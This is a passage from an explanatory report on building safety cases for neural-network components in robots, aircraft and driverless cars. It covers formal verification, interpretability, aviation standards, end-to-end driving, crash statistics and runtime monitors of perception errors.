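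The cells are another source of doubt, because engineers can test only a tiny fraction of them. Even if each pixel's range is divided into just a dark half and a light half, an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 cells. Engineers usually test the cells around photographs they already have and must assume that the rest are similar. They must also assume that their artificial changes resemble real ones. For example, adding slight noise to a photograph of a standing worker does not show how the network reacts when the worker kneels.

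Finally, p is the probability of error on a single input, while the safety target is expressed in dangerous failures per demand. If a worker appears in 50 successive frames, the detector's errors in those frames are likely to be related, so the engineers need a further argument to get from p to the probability of a dangerous failure per demand.

### Proving properties of a network

Some engineers would rather prove that a network never makes a certain kind of error than estimate how often it does. This is possible for some networks because their parts are simple. A common type of neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The function applied to the sum, max(0, x), is called a *ReLU*.

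Suppose a tiny network sets the inspection robot's speed from its distance d to the barrier, where d lies between 0 and 1 metre. It has two neurons,

h₁ = max(0, 2d − 1) and h₂ = max(0, d − 0.5),

and the speed in metres per second is h₁ − h₂. The engineers want to prove that the speed never exceeds 0.6.

A quick method works out each neuron's range separately. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so the speed cannot exceed 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is correct but too loose, because it combines the largest value of h₁ with the smallest value of h₂, and these never occur together.

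The engineers can then split the problem into cases. Up to 0.5 metres, both neurons output zero, so the speed is zero. Beyond 0.5 metres, both outputs are positive, and the speed is (2d − 1) − (d − 0.5) = d − 0.5, which is at most 0.5. The property therefore holds for every distance in the range, including the infinitely many that nobody tested. But each neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could have 2^300, or about 10^90.

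The best-known example with networks of this size is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 networks to imitate the table, and together they take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

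In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) checked properties of these networks. One property is that "clear of conflict" must never get the best score when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast. Their program extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities that is unrelated to the Simplex architecture. It treated the network as a set of such inequalities and split a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. It proved the "clear of conflict" property for all 42 applicable networks in about eight hours altogether. It also found inputs that violated some other properties.

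These proofs cover the advice in certain situations and assume that the sensors are right and the aircraft follows the advice, so they do not show that two aircraft will never collide. They were also possible only because each input, unlike a single pixel in a camera image, has a physical meaning, such as a distance in feet.

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) describes the hybrid design that Fenn and colleagues discussed, which builds on this kind of proof. Engineers divide the possible situations into small boxes, and a verification tool tries to prove that the networks' advice in each box is consistent with the original table. The aircraft uses the networks in the boxes where the proof succeeds and a stored part of the table elsewhere. The networks are analysable within the proven boxes, even though nobody can interpret their weights. This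 works because the table serves as a full specification, which most perception tasks lack.

Verification tools have since become much more powerful. α,β-CROWN, which won the annual competition for such tools every year from 2021 to 2025, can handle image networks with millions of weights. But for images, these tools mostly prove *local robustness*, meaning that no change below a certain size alters the network's answer to one particular photograph. Proving this for 10,000 photographs does not cover a new one that differs from each of them by more than that size. Paterson and colleagues also judged in 2025 that the techniques could not yet handle networks as large as many of those used in industry.

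Dong and colleagues doubt that engineers need such proofs. They argue that every practical application accepts some risk, so it is more useful to know what proportion of altered inputs cause errors than whether any do. This seems reasonable for a robot in a waste store, but less so where somebody might deliberately look for a single alteration that causes an error, such as a sticker on a stop sign.

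### Does interpretability make networks analysable?

Researchers may also learn to read networks. For years, many thought this was hard because a single neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example, in an image network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape shared by cats and cars.

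Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also reports that ordinary improvements in network design have made neurons easier to understand. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense to researchers at first. In a better-designed network of the same size, trained on the same data, 99 to 100% did. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) similarly found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

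The essay, a self-described working hypothesis, has critics. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' workings.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are sparse and that people can describe them concisely. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes one of their experiments, which kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer for each token (a word or part of a word). The model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai then tested 23 models with the same limit on the error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token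 as the smallest, which leaves a reviewer with more to examine.

Even if Cammarata is right, understanding neurons does not by itself put a limit on how often a system fails. Suppose engineers find that a neuron in the robot's detector responds to upright human outlines. They would know to test the detector with crouching workers and perhaps add photographs of them to the training data. But they would not know how often the detector misses a crouching worker, because other neurons might respond to a helmet or a boot. To find out without testing, they would have to establish how all the neurons combine on every relevant image.

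The descriptions would also have to be extremely accurate. A description that correctly predicted a neuron's behaviour in 999 cases out of 1,000 would be a scientific success, but it would still be wrong ten times as often as the detector is allowed to fail. An average such as the 2.9% rise in error is little help in judging the rare inputs that matter most for safety.

Interpretability may help a safety case less directly. When reviewers are confident in the design of conventional software, tests can support stronger claims about it. If researchers learned to read a network well enough to gain similar confidence, tests would support stronger claims about the network too. Reaching that level of understanding seems more likely for a small obstacle detector than for the models Hilton has in mind.

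### What aviation authorities are prepared to accept

Aviation authorities are beginning to define what evidence a learned component needs, but so far only for functions whose failure would be less serious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that it will initially limit how critical AI systems may be and will not allow safety-related ones to keep learning in use. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further and considers systems unsuitable if nobody can follow how they reach decisions.

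In June 2026, EASA also released a draft extending its technical guidance to operations where no person is present and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026). Comments were due by 12 August.

The detailed engineering standard is late. EUROCAE, a European standards body, and its American counterpart SAE International are writing it together as ED-324 and ARP6983. A committee presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication and mentioned about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. According to the presentation, the first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and only up to assurance level C, which excludes the two most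 demanding levels, A and B.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network is at level D because the pilot can ignore its advice. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show that the network complies with the regulations. This evidence includes the network's training data, operating conditions and test results.

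The FAA is concerned that the draft standard puts too much emphasis on how developers build a network and too little on how the finished network performs. AMLAS, which mostly documents development, differs in a similar way from the method of Dong and colleagues, which estimates an error rate. A safety case probably needs both, because a good training record does not show how often a network fails, and an estimated failure rate is hard to believe if nobody knows where the test data came from.

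The new standard could also help designers who prefer guards. Fenn and colleagues found no agreed way to show that a network behind a level A monitor has reached level C, and the standard is meant to provide one. However, Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not initially lower the level a network needs just because it is part of a larger system, which may rule out this arrangement in Europe for now. EASA seems more flexible about AI-based tools that aviation organisations use in their work. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that such a tool may not need its own approval if its output is fully and independently verified.

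## Fourth view: learn the whole task and judge the whole system

The safety case for the stop-sign detector depended on the network having its own task, with an output that engineers could test. Some developers instead train one network, or a few networks together, to turn sensor readings directly into actions, and judge the performance of the whole machine. Engineers call this *end-to-end learning*.

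*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) describes an influential demonstration by the chipmaker Nvidia. Bojarski and colleagues trained a network on about 72 hours of human driving to produce a steering angle directly from a front camera's image, without labelled lane markings. They argued that training adjusts every part of such a network to improve the driving itself. When engineers divide the task into steps such as lane detection, they choose steps that people can understand, which may not be the best ones for driving.

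The British company Wayve made a similar case in 2021 for replacing hand-designed driving software with learning. Tesla is the best-known carmaker to hold this view. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, said in October 2025 that it is very hard to write down the trade-offs a driver makes, such as whether to go through a deep puddle or briefly use the oncoming lane. He also called the boundary between perceiving, predicting and planning ill-defined. One flock of birds may be about to cross the road while another is standing still, and a list of object types and positions can't easily record that difference.

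This argument about lost information has a simple mathematical form. Let x be the sensor data, g(x) the summary that a perception module passes on, and L the cost of driving badly. Then

min E[L(plan based on x)] ≤ min E[L(plan based on g(x))],

where each minimum is over all possible planners. A planner that receives the raw data can always compute the summary for itself, so the best one can do no worse than the best planner that sees only the summary.

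A second argument is that errors build up. A chain of five modules may need every module to be right. If each is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, the chain is right only about 95% of the time. Training the modules together lets the later ones learn to compensate for mistakes that the earlier ones often make.

A small experiment with a two-armed robot fits the first argument. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) compared several ways of using GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. When the model controlled the robot directly from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder test of selecting objects, against 30% for a conventional control program. When it had to choose from a menu of ready-made movements described in words, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at an easier test. The menu may have limited the model's performance,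 though a better menu or a better conventional program might have come closer to the results of direct control.

The inequality doesn't account for how much data it takes to find the best planner. In 2016, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua, who run the driver-assistance company Mobileye, described cases in which reaching very high accuracy takes exponentially more examples with end-to-end training than with separately trained modules. Mobileye sells systems with separate modules, so it has an interest in the question, but the result is mathematical. It proves that the disadvantage can occur, but doesn't establish whether it occurs in driving. Developers with millions of cars on the road may also have enough data for it not to matter.

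### What merging does to the count

Suppose a car uses five neural networks, one each to detect other road users, read signs and lights, find the lanes, predict how everyone will move, and choose a path. If the developers merge them into one, the number of opaque components falls by 80%.

If the car had the inspection robot's target, a test of the whole car would need 30,000 failure-free demands both before and after the merger. The merger would seem to reduce the testing, from 750,000 demands to 30,000, only if each network had to meet its own share of the target. The merged network is also no easier to analyse than the five were.

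A merged network is harder to inspect. A reviewer could check whether a separate sign reader finds each stop sign in 95% of frames. Once the sign reader is merged into the larger network, the reviewer can only watch whether the car stops, and it may stop because the car in front did. If it fails to stop, nobody can easily tell whether the network missed the sign, misread it or treated it as applying to another lane.

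Learning the whole task also leaves a monitor with less information. When the system has a separate detector, the monitor can compare the detector's list of objects with laser scanner readings and slow the car when they disagree. When one model learns the whole task, the monitor can check only the planned path. It can still catch a path that leads into a wall, but not one that goes past a stop sign without stopping.

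Developers can get some of this back by training the network to produce extra outputs, such as a map of the occupied space around the car. Elluswamy says Tesla's network can do this. However, the steering may not depend on the extra output. A network could mark a cyclist correctly on its map and still steer as if the road were empty, so a safety case that relied on the map would need evidence that the steering rarely conflicts with it.

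*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu and colleagues, 2023) takes a middle course. Its system has separate modules for tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, but the developers train them together with planning as the goal. The modules pass each other learned features, which carry more information than a list of objects. This design looks worse than one merged network if we only count hard-to-analyse components, but it gives a reviewer more to examine because each module still produces readable output.

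### Simulation and scenario tests

Since developers cannot argue that the system is safe by examining its parts, their evidence has to come from how the whole system behaves. Much of it comes from simulation, which can cover situations too dangerous to stage on a road. For example, developers can simulate a child running out from behind a parked van, and vary the child's speed, the car's speed, the gap, the light, the rain and the road surface. With ten values for each of these six variables, there are a million versions of the scenario.

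The simulation has to respond to what the car does. An easier method replays recorded drives and measures how far the network's planned path is from the human driver's, but the results can be badly misleading. Researchers found in 2023 and 2024 that on a popular set of recordings, simple networks given no camera images, only the car's own motion and a command such as "turn left", scored about as well as elaborate end-to-end systems. Most of the recordings showed uneventful driving, where carrying on as before is usually right. Replays also hide drift. A network that steers slightly too far left in every frame gets a good score, because the next recorded frame puts it back in the middle of the lane.

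Even a responsive simulation may not predict how an end-to-end network will drive, because the network reacts to pixels. A planner that receives a list of objects gets the same kind of list in a simulator as on the road, but a network that receives images may react differently to simulated rain than to real rain. Developers usually cannot say which features of the image the network uses, so they need road tests to show that the simulation predicts what the car does.

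### Crash records

The most direct evidence comes from driving on public roads. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has by far the largest published record with nobody at the wheel, which it puts at about 271 million miles in five American urban areas up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of fault.

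Waymo reports 95% (55) fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. This implies that Waymo had three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, chance could have noticeably affected the 95% figure. If the human rate is exact and crashes occur independently, three crashes are consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from 85% to 99%.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, covered fewer miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026), Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The table shows the same rough calculation for each result.

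| Source and type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range from chance alone (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Waymo: airbag deployed in any vehicle | 435 | 78 | 82% | 78–86% |
| TechSpot, on the insurers' study: crashes | 203 | 64 | 68% | 60–76% |

The ranges leave out errors in the human crash rates, which may be larger than the errors they include. For instance, many people never report minor crashes, so researchers have to estimate the number of unreported ones. The average can also hide differences between cities. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as the exception.

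eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports on a peer-reviewed study of about 56 million Waymo miles. The study found reductions of 96% in crashes at intersections, 92% in crashes with pedestrians and 82% in crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists. It also found an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries. The later figure of 95% is based on almost five times as many miles.

These results are weak evidence about deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would have had about three in Waymo's 271 million miles, or fewer if city streets are safer than the national average. By the 3/n rule, even a record with no fatal crashes could only just show that Waymo was no worse than human drivers. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

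A fleet of this size does make it easier to check new software. Human drivers have about one serious-injury crash per 4.7 million miles in these areas, so 14 million miles without one would show with 95% confidence that a new version was better than the average driver. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 50 million miles between April and June 2026, so it could collect this evidence in under a month. Equivalent evidence for fatal crashes would take more than a year. The operator of one robot in a waste store could not collect evidence this way. Doing so also exposes the public to the new version before the operator knows how safe it is, so the simulations and track tests still have to justify the release.

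Fleet data measure a whole system and do not show which part of its design made it safe. Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and laser scanners with detailed maps, remote staff who can advise the car, and regular maintenance. Measuring how much the learned driver contributes would require running the same cars without one of the other parts, which would be hard to justify on public roads. A developer whose cars have only cameras cannot use Waymo's record as evidence that its own cars are safe. It is also not evidence that one large network is safer than several smaller ones, because Waymo has changed its software many times over the period the record covers.

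### Learned drivers with a conventional safety layer

Several developers now combine end-to-end learning with the kind of safeguard that the second view recommends. Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz announced such a system for the CLA car in January 2026. An end-to-end network does most of the driving, while a "classical safety stack" built from conventional modules runs in parallel. Nvidia says the network handles complicated traffic naturally and the classical stack adds redundancy and guardrails. The system assists a human driver, who must keep watching the road and so acts as another safeguard.

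Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that in the company's newer Alpamayo system, an evaluator judges whether the learned driver can handle the situation with high confidence, and if not, the classical stack takes over. This resembles the Simplex architecture, but a Simplex monitor does not have to rely on the network at all. An evaluator that relies on confidence has to identify correctly when the network is likely to be wrong. Adelard's warning about confidence scores applies here, because a network can report high confidence that a road is clear when there is a pedestrian on it.

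Waymo described its own design in December 2025. The company trains a large model end to end, but the model also produces structured outputs, such as the objects around the car and the layout of the road. A separate onboard layer checks each path the model generates. Waymo says the structured outputs make these checks possible and also help with simulation. The checking layer's value depends on where it gets its information. If it uses only the objects the model detects, it will approve a path through a pedestrian the model has missed.

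Neither company has published enough to show how much its safety case relies on each half. Unless the conventional layer can prevent a particular kind of accident on its own, the case still depends on how the whole car performs.

### General models in control of robots

End-to-end control has spread from cars to robots, where the tasks vary much more. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest *vision-language-action model*, a network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz on working production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the right order. One model kept track of the overall job while another moved the arms and hands. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports a success rate of 96% (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026).

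DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, and a success rate means little without it. If the robot succeeded 24 times out of 25, its true rate could be as low as 80%, whereas if it succeeded 960 times out of 1,000, the true rate is almost certainly above 94%. One failure in 25 would be a nuisance if the robot dropped a bracket, but unacceptable if it failed to avoid a person. Performance on other tasks varies. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) that, compared with an earlier model, success rose from 0 to 93% at closing the lid of a toolbox and from 0 to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

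General-purpose language models can now also do some of this. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave them a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model could practise five times and keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

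GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes when adding on an abacus, playing a melody on a toy piano or fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none ever got all the laundry into the washing machine. In every navigation attempt, every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package. That is ten successes out of ten for each model, but a model that fails about one time in four could also get that result.

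The models are improving quickly. The robotics company XDOF tested them on a real two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. The Chinese outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done before in this test. In an index that combines several benchmarks, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general language models first and second, ahead of every model designed for robots. The best system for each benchmark completes 43% of the tasks at least four times out of five, up from 25% three months earlier.

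These results strengthen the case that one general model can replace many special-purpose components. They are weaker evidence about safety, because the tests mostly measure whether the robot finishes its task. A robot that brushes against a bystander while putting a box on the right shelf would count as a success unless the test also recorded contact. Rapid progress also complicates a safety case, because operators will want to switch to a much better model every few months, and tests of the old model may not apply to the new one.

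### What standards and rules ask

The main standards for driverless vehicles do not specify how many learned components a system should use. *UL 4600*, a voluntary American standard now in its third edition (2023), sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain. It covers hazards, machine learning, training data, maintenance and the measurements used after release to check whether the case's assumptions still hold. It does not set a pass mark or prescribe a design. A developer of an end-to-end system can follow it, but must explain how the evidence covers hazards that separate modules would have addressed one by one.

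*ISO/PAS 8800*, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and reviews after three years. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI from those for the vehicle, manage the data throughout the system's life, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. In an end-to-end car, the AI is nearly the whole driving system, so the step from the vehicle's requirements to the AI's is much shorter than it was for the stop-sign detector, and a reviewer has fewer points at which to check the reasoning.

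In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules approved two documents on automated driving for different groups of countries. One is a global technical regulation, which each country can adopt through its own laws. It would not change American law automatically, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and it is not yet in force. UN News expected the new rules to take effect in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but the official UN notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. It will be adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

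Both documents put the safety case at the centre. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system; tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads; a recorder in each vehicle; and a process for reporting problems after release. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the meetings, notes that the rules rely more on these measures than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The requirements for driving itself are broad. The car's behaviour "shall not cause a collision", and the car must detect and respond to whatever matters for driving. Sidley points out that the draft sets no numerical thresholds and requires no particular technology. The developer of an end-to-end system can therefore try to show that the car detects pedestrians by showing that it avoids them.

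UN News reports that an automated car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. This is a higher standard than the one in the crash comparisons, because the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A car with fewer crashes than average might still cause some that a competent driver would easily have avoided. To find out, a manufacturer would have to look at individual crashes. More specific guidance on AI is at an early stage. In May 2026, a separate UN working group on AI in vehicles had only draft documents on definitions, uses, risks and emerging practice.

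## Can the monitor be simple if it must perceive the world?

A monitor can check a planned path with simple geometry if it has a reliable map of the obstacles. But in many systems a neural network builds that map, and the network's errors can make the monitor's check wrong. Supporters of simple monitors have to explain where else the monitor could get its information. Critics can reply that on a public road the only other source is a second component that is also hard to analyse.

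### A correct check on an incomplete map

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 15 metres to stop. Many times a second, a monitor receives the planned path and a list of obstacles with their positions. It applies the brakes if any obstacle on the list is within a metre of the path and less than 16 metres ahead.

Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the lane 30 metres ahead of the car. The network that lists obstacles for the monitor has detected a parked van and two cyclists but missed the pedestrian. The monitor checks that the planned path avoids the van and the cyclists, then lets the car continue. The network keeps missing the pedestrian as the car approaches, so the monitor still lets the car continue at 20, 10 and 5 metres.

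Even when the monitor works correctly, the car can fail to brake for an obstacle that the network left off the list. As with the inspection robot's decision program, a proof about the monitor could cover every stationary obstacle on the list but none that is missing from it. If the network completely misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the monitored car fails to brake for one in 1,000, however good the proof is. The monitor can still catch other errors, such as a planned path that runs through a pedestrian who is on the list.

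### Why the model of the world matters

*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats this question as the central problem for guards. Any system that acts effectively needs a model of its surroundings to predict what its actions will do. Bloomfield and Rushby's longer report divides this model into a *local model*, which records what is nearby and where it is, and a *domain model*, which describes how those things behave, including braking, tyre friction and human reaction times.

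Engineers can write down the domain model and check it. A simple control system can read its local model straight from instruments, such as a thermometer in a tank. A driverless car has to infer its local model from camera images and laser points, usually with neural networks, so the model is as hard to assure as the networks.

The model can be wrong even when the sensors work. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then changed its classification of her several times, between vehicle, "other", bicycle and unknown, so the tracking software never determined her path. Bloomfield and Rushby write that developers now have better ways to combine sensors, but that nobody knows how to assure them.

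Their argument is about the claims a safety case can support. Learned perception may still work well in practice, as Waymo's crash record suggests. But a monitor does little to make up for weak evidence about a network if it depends on that same network.

### Simpler sensors

One way to keep the monitor simple is to give it its own sensor and an easier task. Bansal, Kim and colleagues point out in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) that a car can avoid a collision without identifying the obstacle. It needs to detect that something is there and must not overestimate the distance. An underestimate only makes the car more cautious. Such a check would not have depended on the changing labels in the Uber crash.

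The same researchers built a full design around this idea in *Perception Simplex* (2022). Its safety layer uses a laser scanner with many beams stacked at different angles. On flat ground, neighbouring beams hit points at almost the same height. If the slope from one point to the next changes by more than 10 degrees, the program marks an obstacle. The program needs no training, and engineers can calculate from the beam angles how tall an obstacle must be for the program to detect it at a given distance.

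That distance then sets a speed limit. If the car has a distance D in which to stop, brakes at a and reacts after a delay L, its greatest safe speed is

v = √(a²L² + 2aD) − aL.

Bansal and colleagues calculate a speed limit of 17.7 metres per second (64 kilometres per hour) for their simulated car, which brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared and has to detect obstacles 0.75 metres high. At that speed, the car needs about 21 metres to stop. The limit is this low, even though the scanner has a range of 100 metres, because the beams spread out and fewer of them hit a low obstacle far away. The calculation assumes a delay of only a hundredth of a second. With a delay of half a second, the limit would be about 14.4 metres per second.

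They also tried the detection program on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Of 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision, it appeared to miss 163. The researchers inspected these by hand and found that 153 had inaccurate labels and that in the other 10 the program had split a vehicle into two parts. They concluded that it had missed none. The count includes the same obstacles in successive frames, so the result is much weaker evidence than 7,565 independent tests would be.

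The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and depends on the weather. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts the scanner's range to a tenth, which would lower the speed limit in the example to about 12 metres per second. Dense fog cuts the range to a hundredth, or 1 metre. The lowest beam reaches the ground 3.9 metres away, so in dense fog the scanner can't detect the ground and the program has no usable data.

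The analysis also leaves out false alarms, which may be the greater problem in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car that recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple guard detects an unidentified obstruction and brakes hard, and the car behind may hit it. To avoid this, the main system has to predict when the guard will act and may have to choose a worse manoeuvre. A braking guard is also useless against many kinds of accident. In tests by the American Automobile Association, the automatic emergency braking then on sale prevented some rear-end collisions but no sideways collisions at junctions.

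### Physical limits

Designers can reduce the need for perception further by making contact harmless. Suppose the inspection robot has a soft bumper that compresses by up to 5 centimetres, with a switch that starts the brakes 0.05 seconds after contact. Braking at 1 metre per second squared, the robot can stop within those 5 centimetres if it moves no faster than about 0.27 metres per second. At that speed, it would take almost four times as long to drive along an aisle. The safety case would also have to consider contact away from the bumper, such as a wheel running over a hand on the floor.

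This does not help a car in traffic. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 7.5 metres per second squared takes almost 7 metres to stop, so its bumper would have to be that deep.

Limits on where a system may go work at higher speeds because a monitor can check them from position alone, as with a drone that must stay inside a block of airspace. But the monitor does not detect people who enter the area, so the operator has to keep them out with fences and procedures, or accept that the limit protects only those outside.

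### A second perception system and checks over time

If a simple sensor would intervene too often, designers can add a second learned perception system that differs from the first. It can have an easier task, such as drawing a loose box around every solid object without identifying it. In the cardboard box example, the second system could make the car change lanes early enough that emergency braking isn't needed.

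Bloomfield and Rushby would rely on it only to reduce the number of emergency stops, as with the limitation system in a nuclear power station. The two perception systems will sometimes disagree. If the car brakes whenever either one reports an obstacle, it brakes for the false alarms of both. If software merges their reports, the merging can go wrong, as it did in the Uber car. The second system also doesn't help when both miss the same pedestrian.

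A monitor can also look for contradictions over time. If a cyclist is on the list in one scan and missing from the next, and nothing could be hiding them, there is probably an error. In *predictive processing*, which Bloomfield and Rushby suggest as a possible route to a trustworthy model, the system uses its model to predict what the sensors will register next and treats a large difference as a sign that the model is wrong. For example, a car ahead may suddenly disappear because a white lorry, which the cameras cannot distinguish from the clouds, has moved in front of it. The system could infer that something is hiding the car, and slow down.

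This is a research proposal and gives no measured failure rates. Comparing successive lists would not reveal a pedestrian whom the network never detected. Comparing predictions with the raw images might reveal one, but the monitor would then have to tell an unexpected person from an unexpected shadow, which is again a perception task.

### Detecting when perception is likely to fail

Other monitors use learned perception and try to detect when it is unreliable. Many of them look for images that differ from the training data. This helps only if the network's errors occur mainly on such images.

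In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) ran an object detector on 2,693 everyday photographs of people, and it found 64.3% of the people. They then used three standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs to reject suspicious photographs. In the photographs that remained, the object detector still found only between 65.1% and 65.5% of the people. The photographs resembled the training data, but the object detector missed people in them anyway.

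A monitor trained on the object detector's actual failures did much better. It compares signals inside the detector with those of a general-purpose image network. At a setting meant to reject 5% of the photographs in which the detector had found everyone, the share of people found in the accepted photographs rose to 84.5%. But on six sets of unusual images, including sketches, tattoos and bad weather, the average was only 34.2%, compared with 29.1% without a monitor. This monitor is also a large neural network, so a safety case that relied on it would have to answer the same questions about training data and testing as before.

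False alarms are a problem for these monitors too. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combined three monitors for a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. One checked that the aircraft was on a normal approach, one looked for pictures with unusual brightness, colour or detail, and one looked for unusual activity inside the network. The network made an error in 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic pictures. The monitors caught about half of these errors, but they also rejected pictures that the network had got right, which made up 31% of the total. The aircraft would lose two fifths of its pictures, and the error rate in those it kept would be 17.7%, only slightly lower than before. Dario and colleagues consider this kind of loss too high for safety-critical use.

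The second monitor was more useful when the pictures were badly degraded. It rejected every picture with medium or strong defocus blur, so a monitor like it could reveal an out-of-focus camera. But it rejected only about a fifth of the pictures with medium frosted-glass blur.

Using several frames in succession has helped only a little. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tried to predict when a network that reads laser scans had missed a road user ahead, which happened in 918 of 6,019 test frames. Given a random frame with a miss and a random frame without one, their monitor gave the frame with the miss a higher alarm score 68.6% of the time when it used single frames and 70.4% when it used four. Guessing would achieve 50%. The network's own confidence did worse than guessing, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and so more chances of a high confidence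 score.

To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor had to raise an alarm on about 76% of the frames without one. That makes roughly 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones, so an alarm raises the probability that a frame contains a miss only from 15% to about 18%. Yatbaz and colleagues offer the monitor as a low-overhead additional signal and do not suggest relying on it alone.

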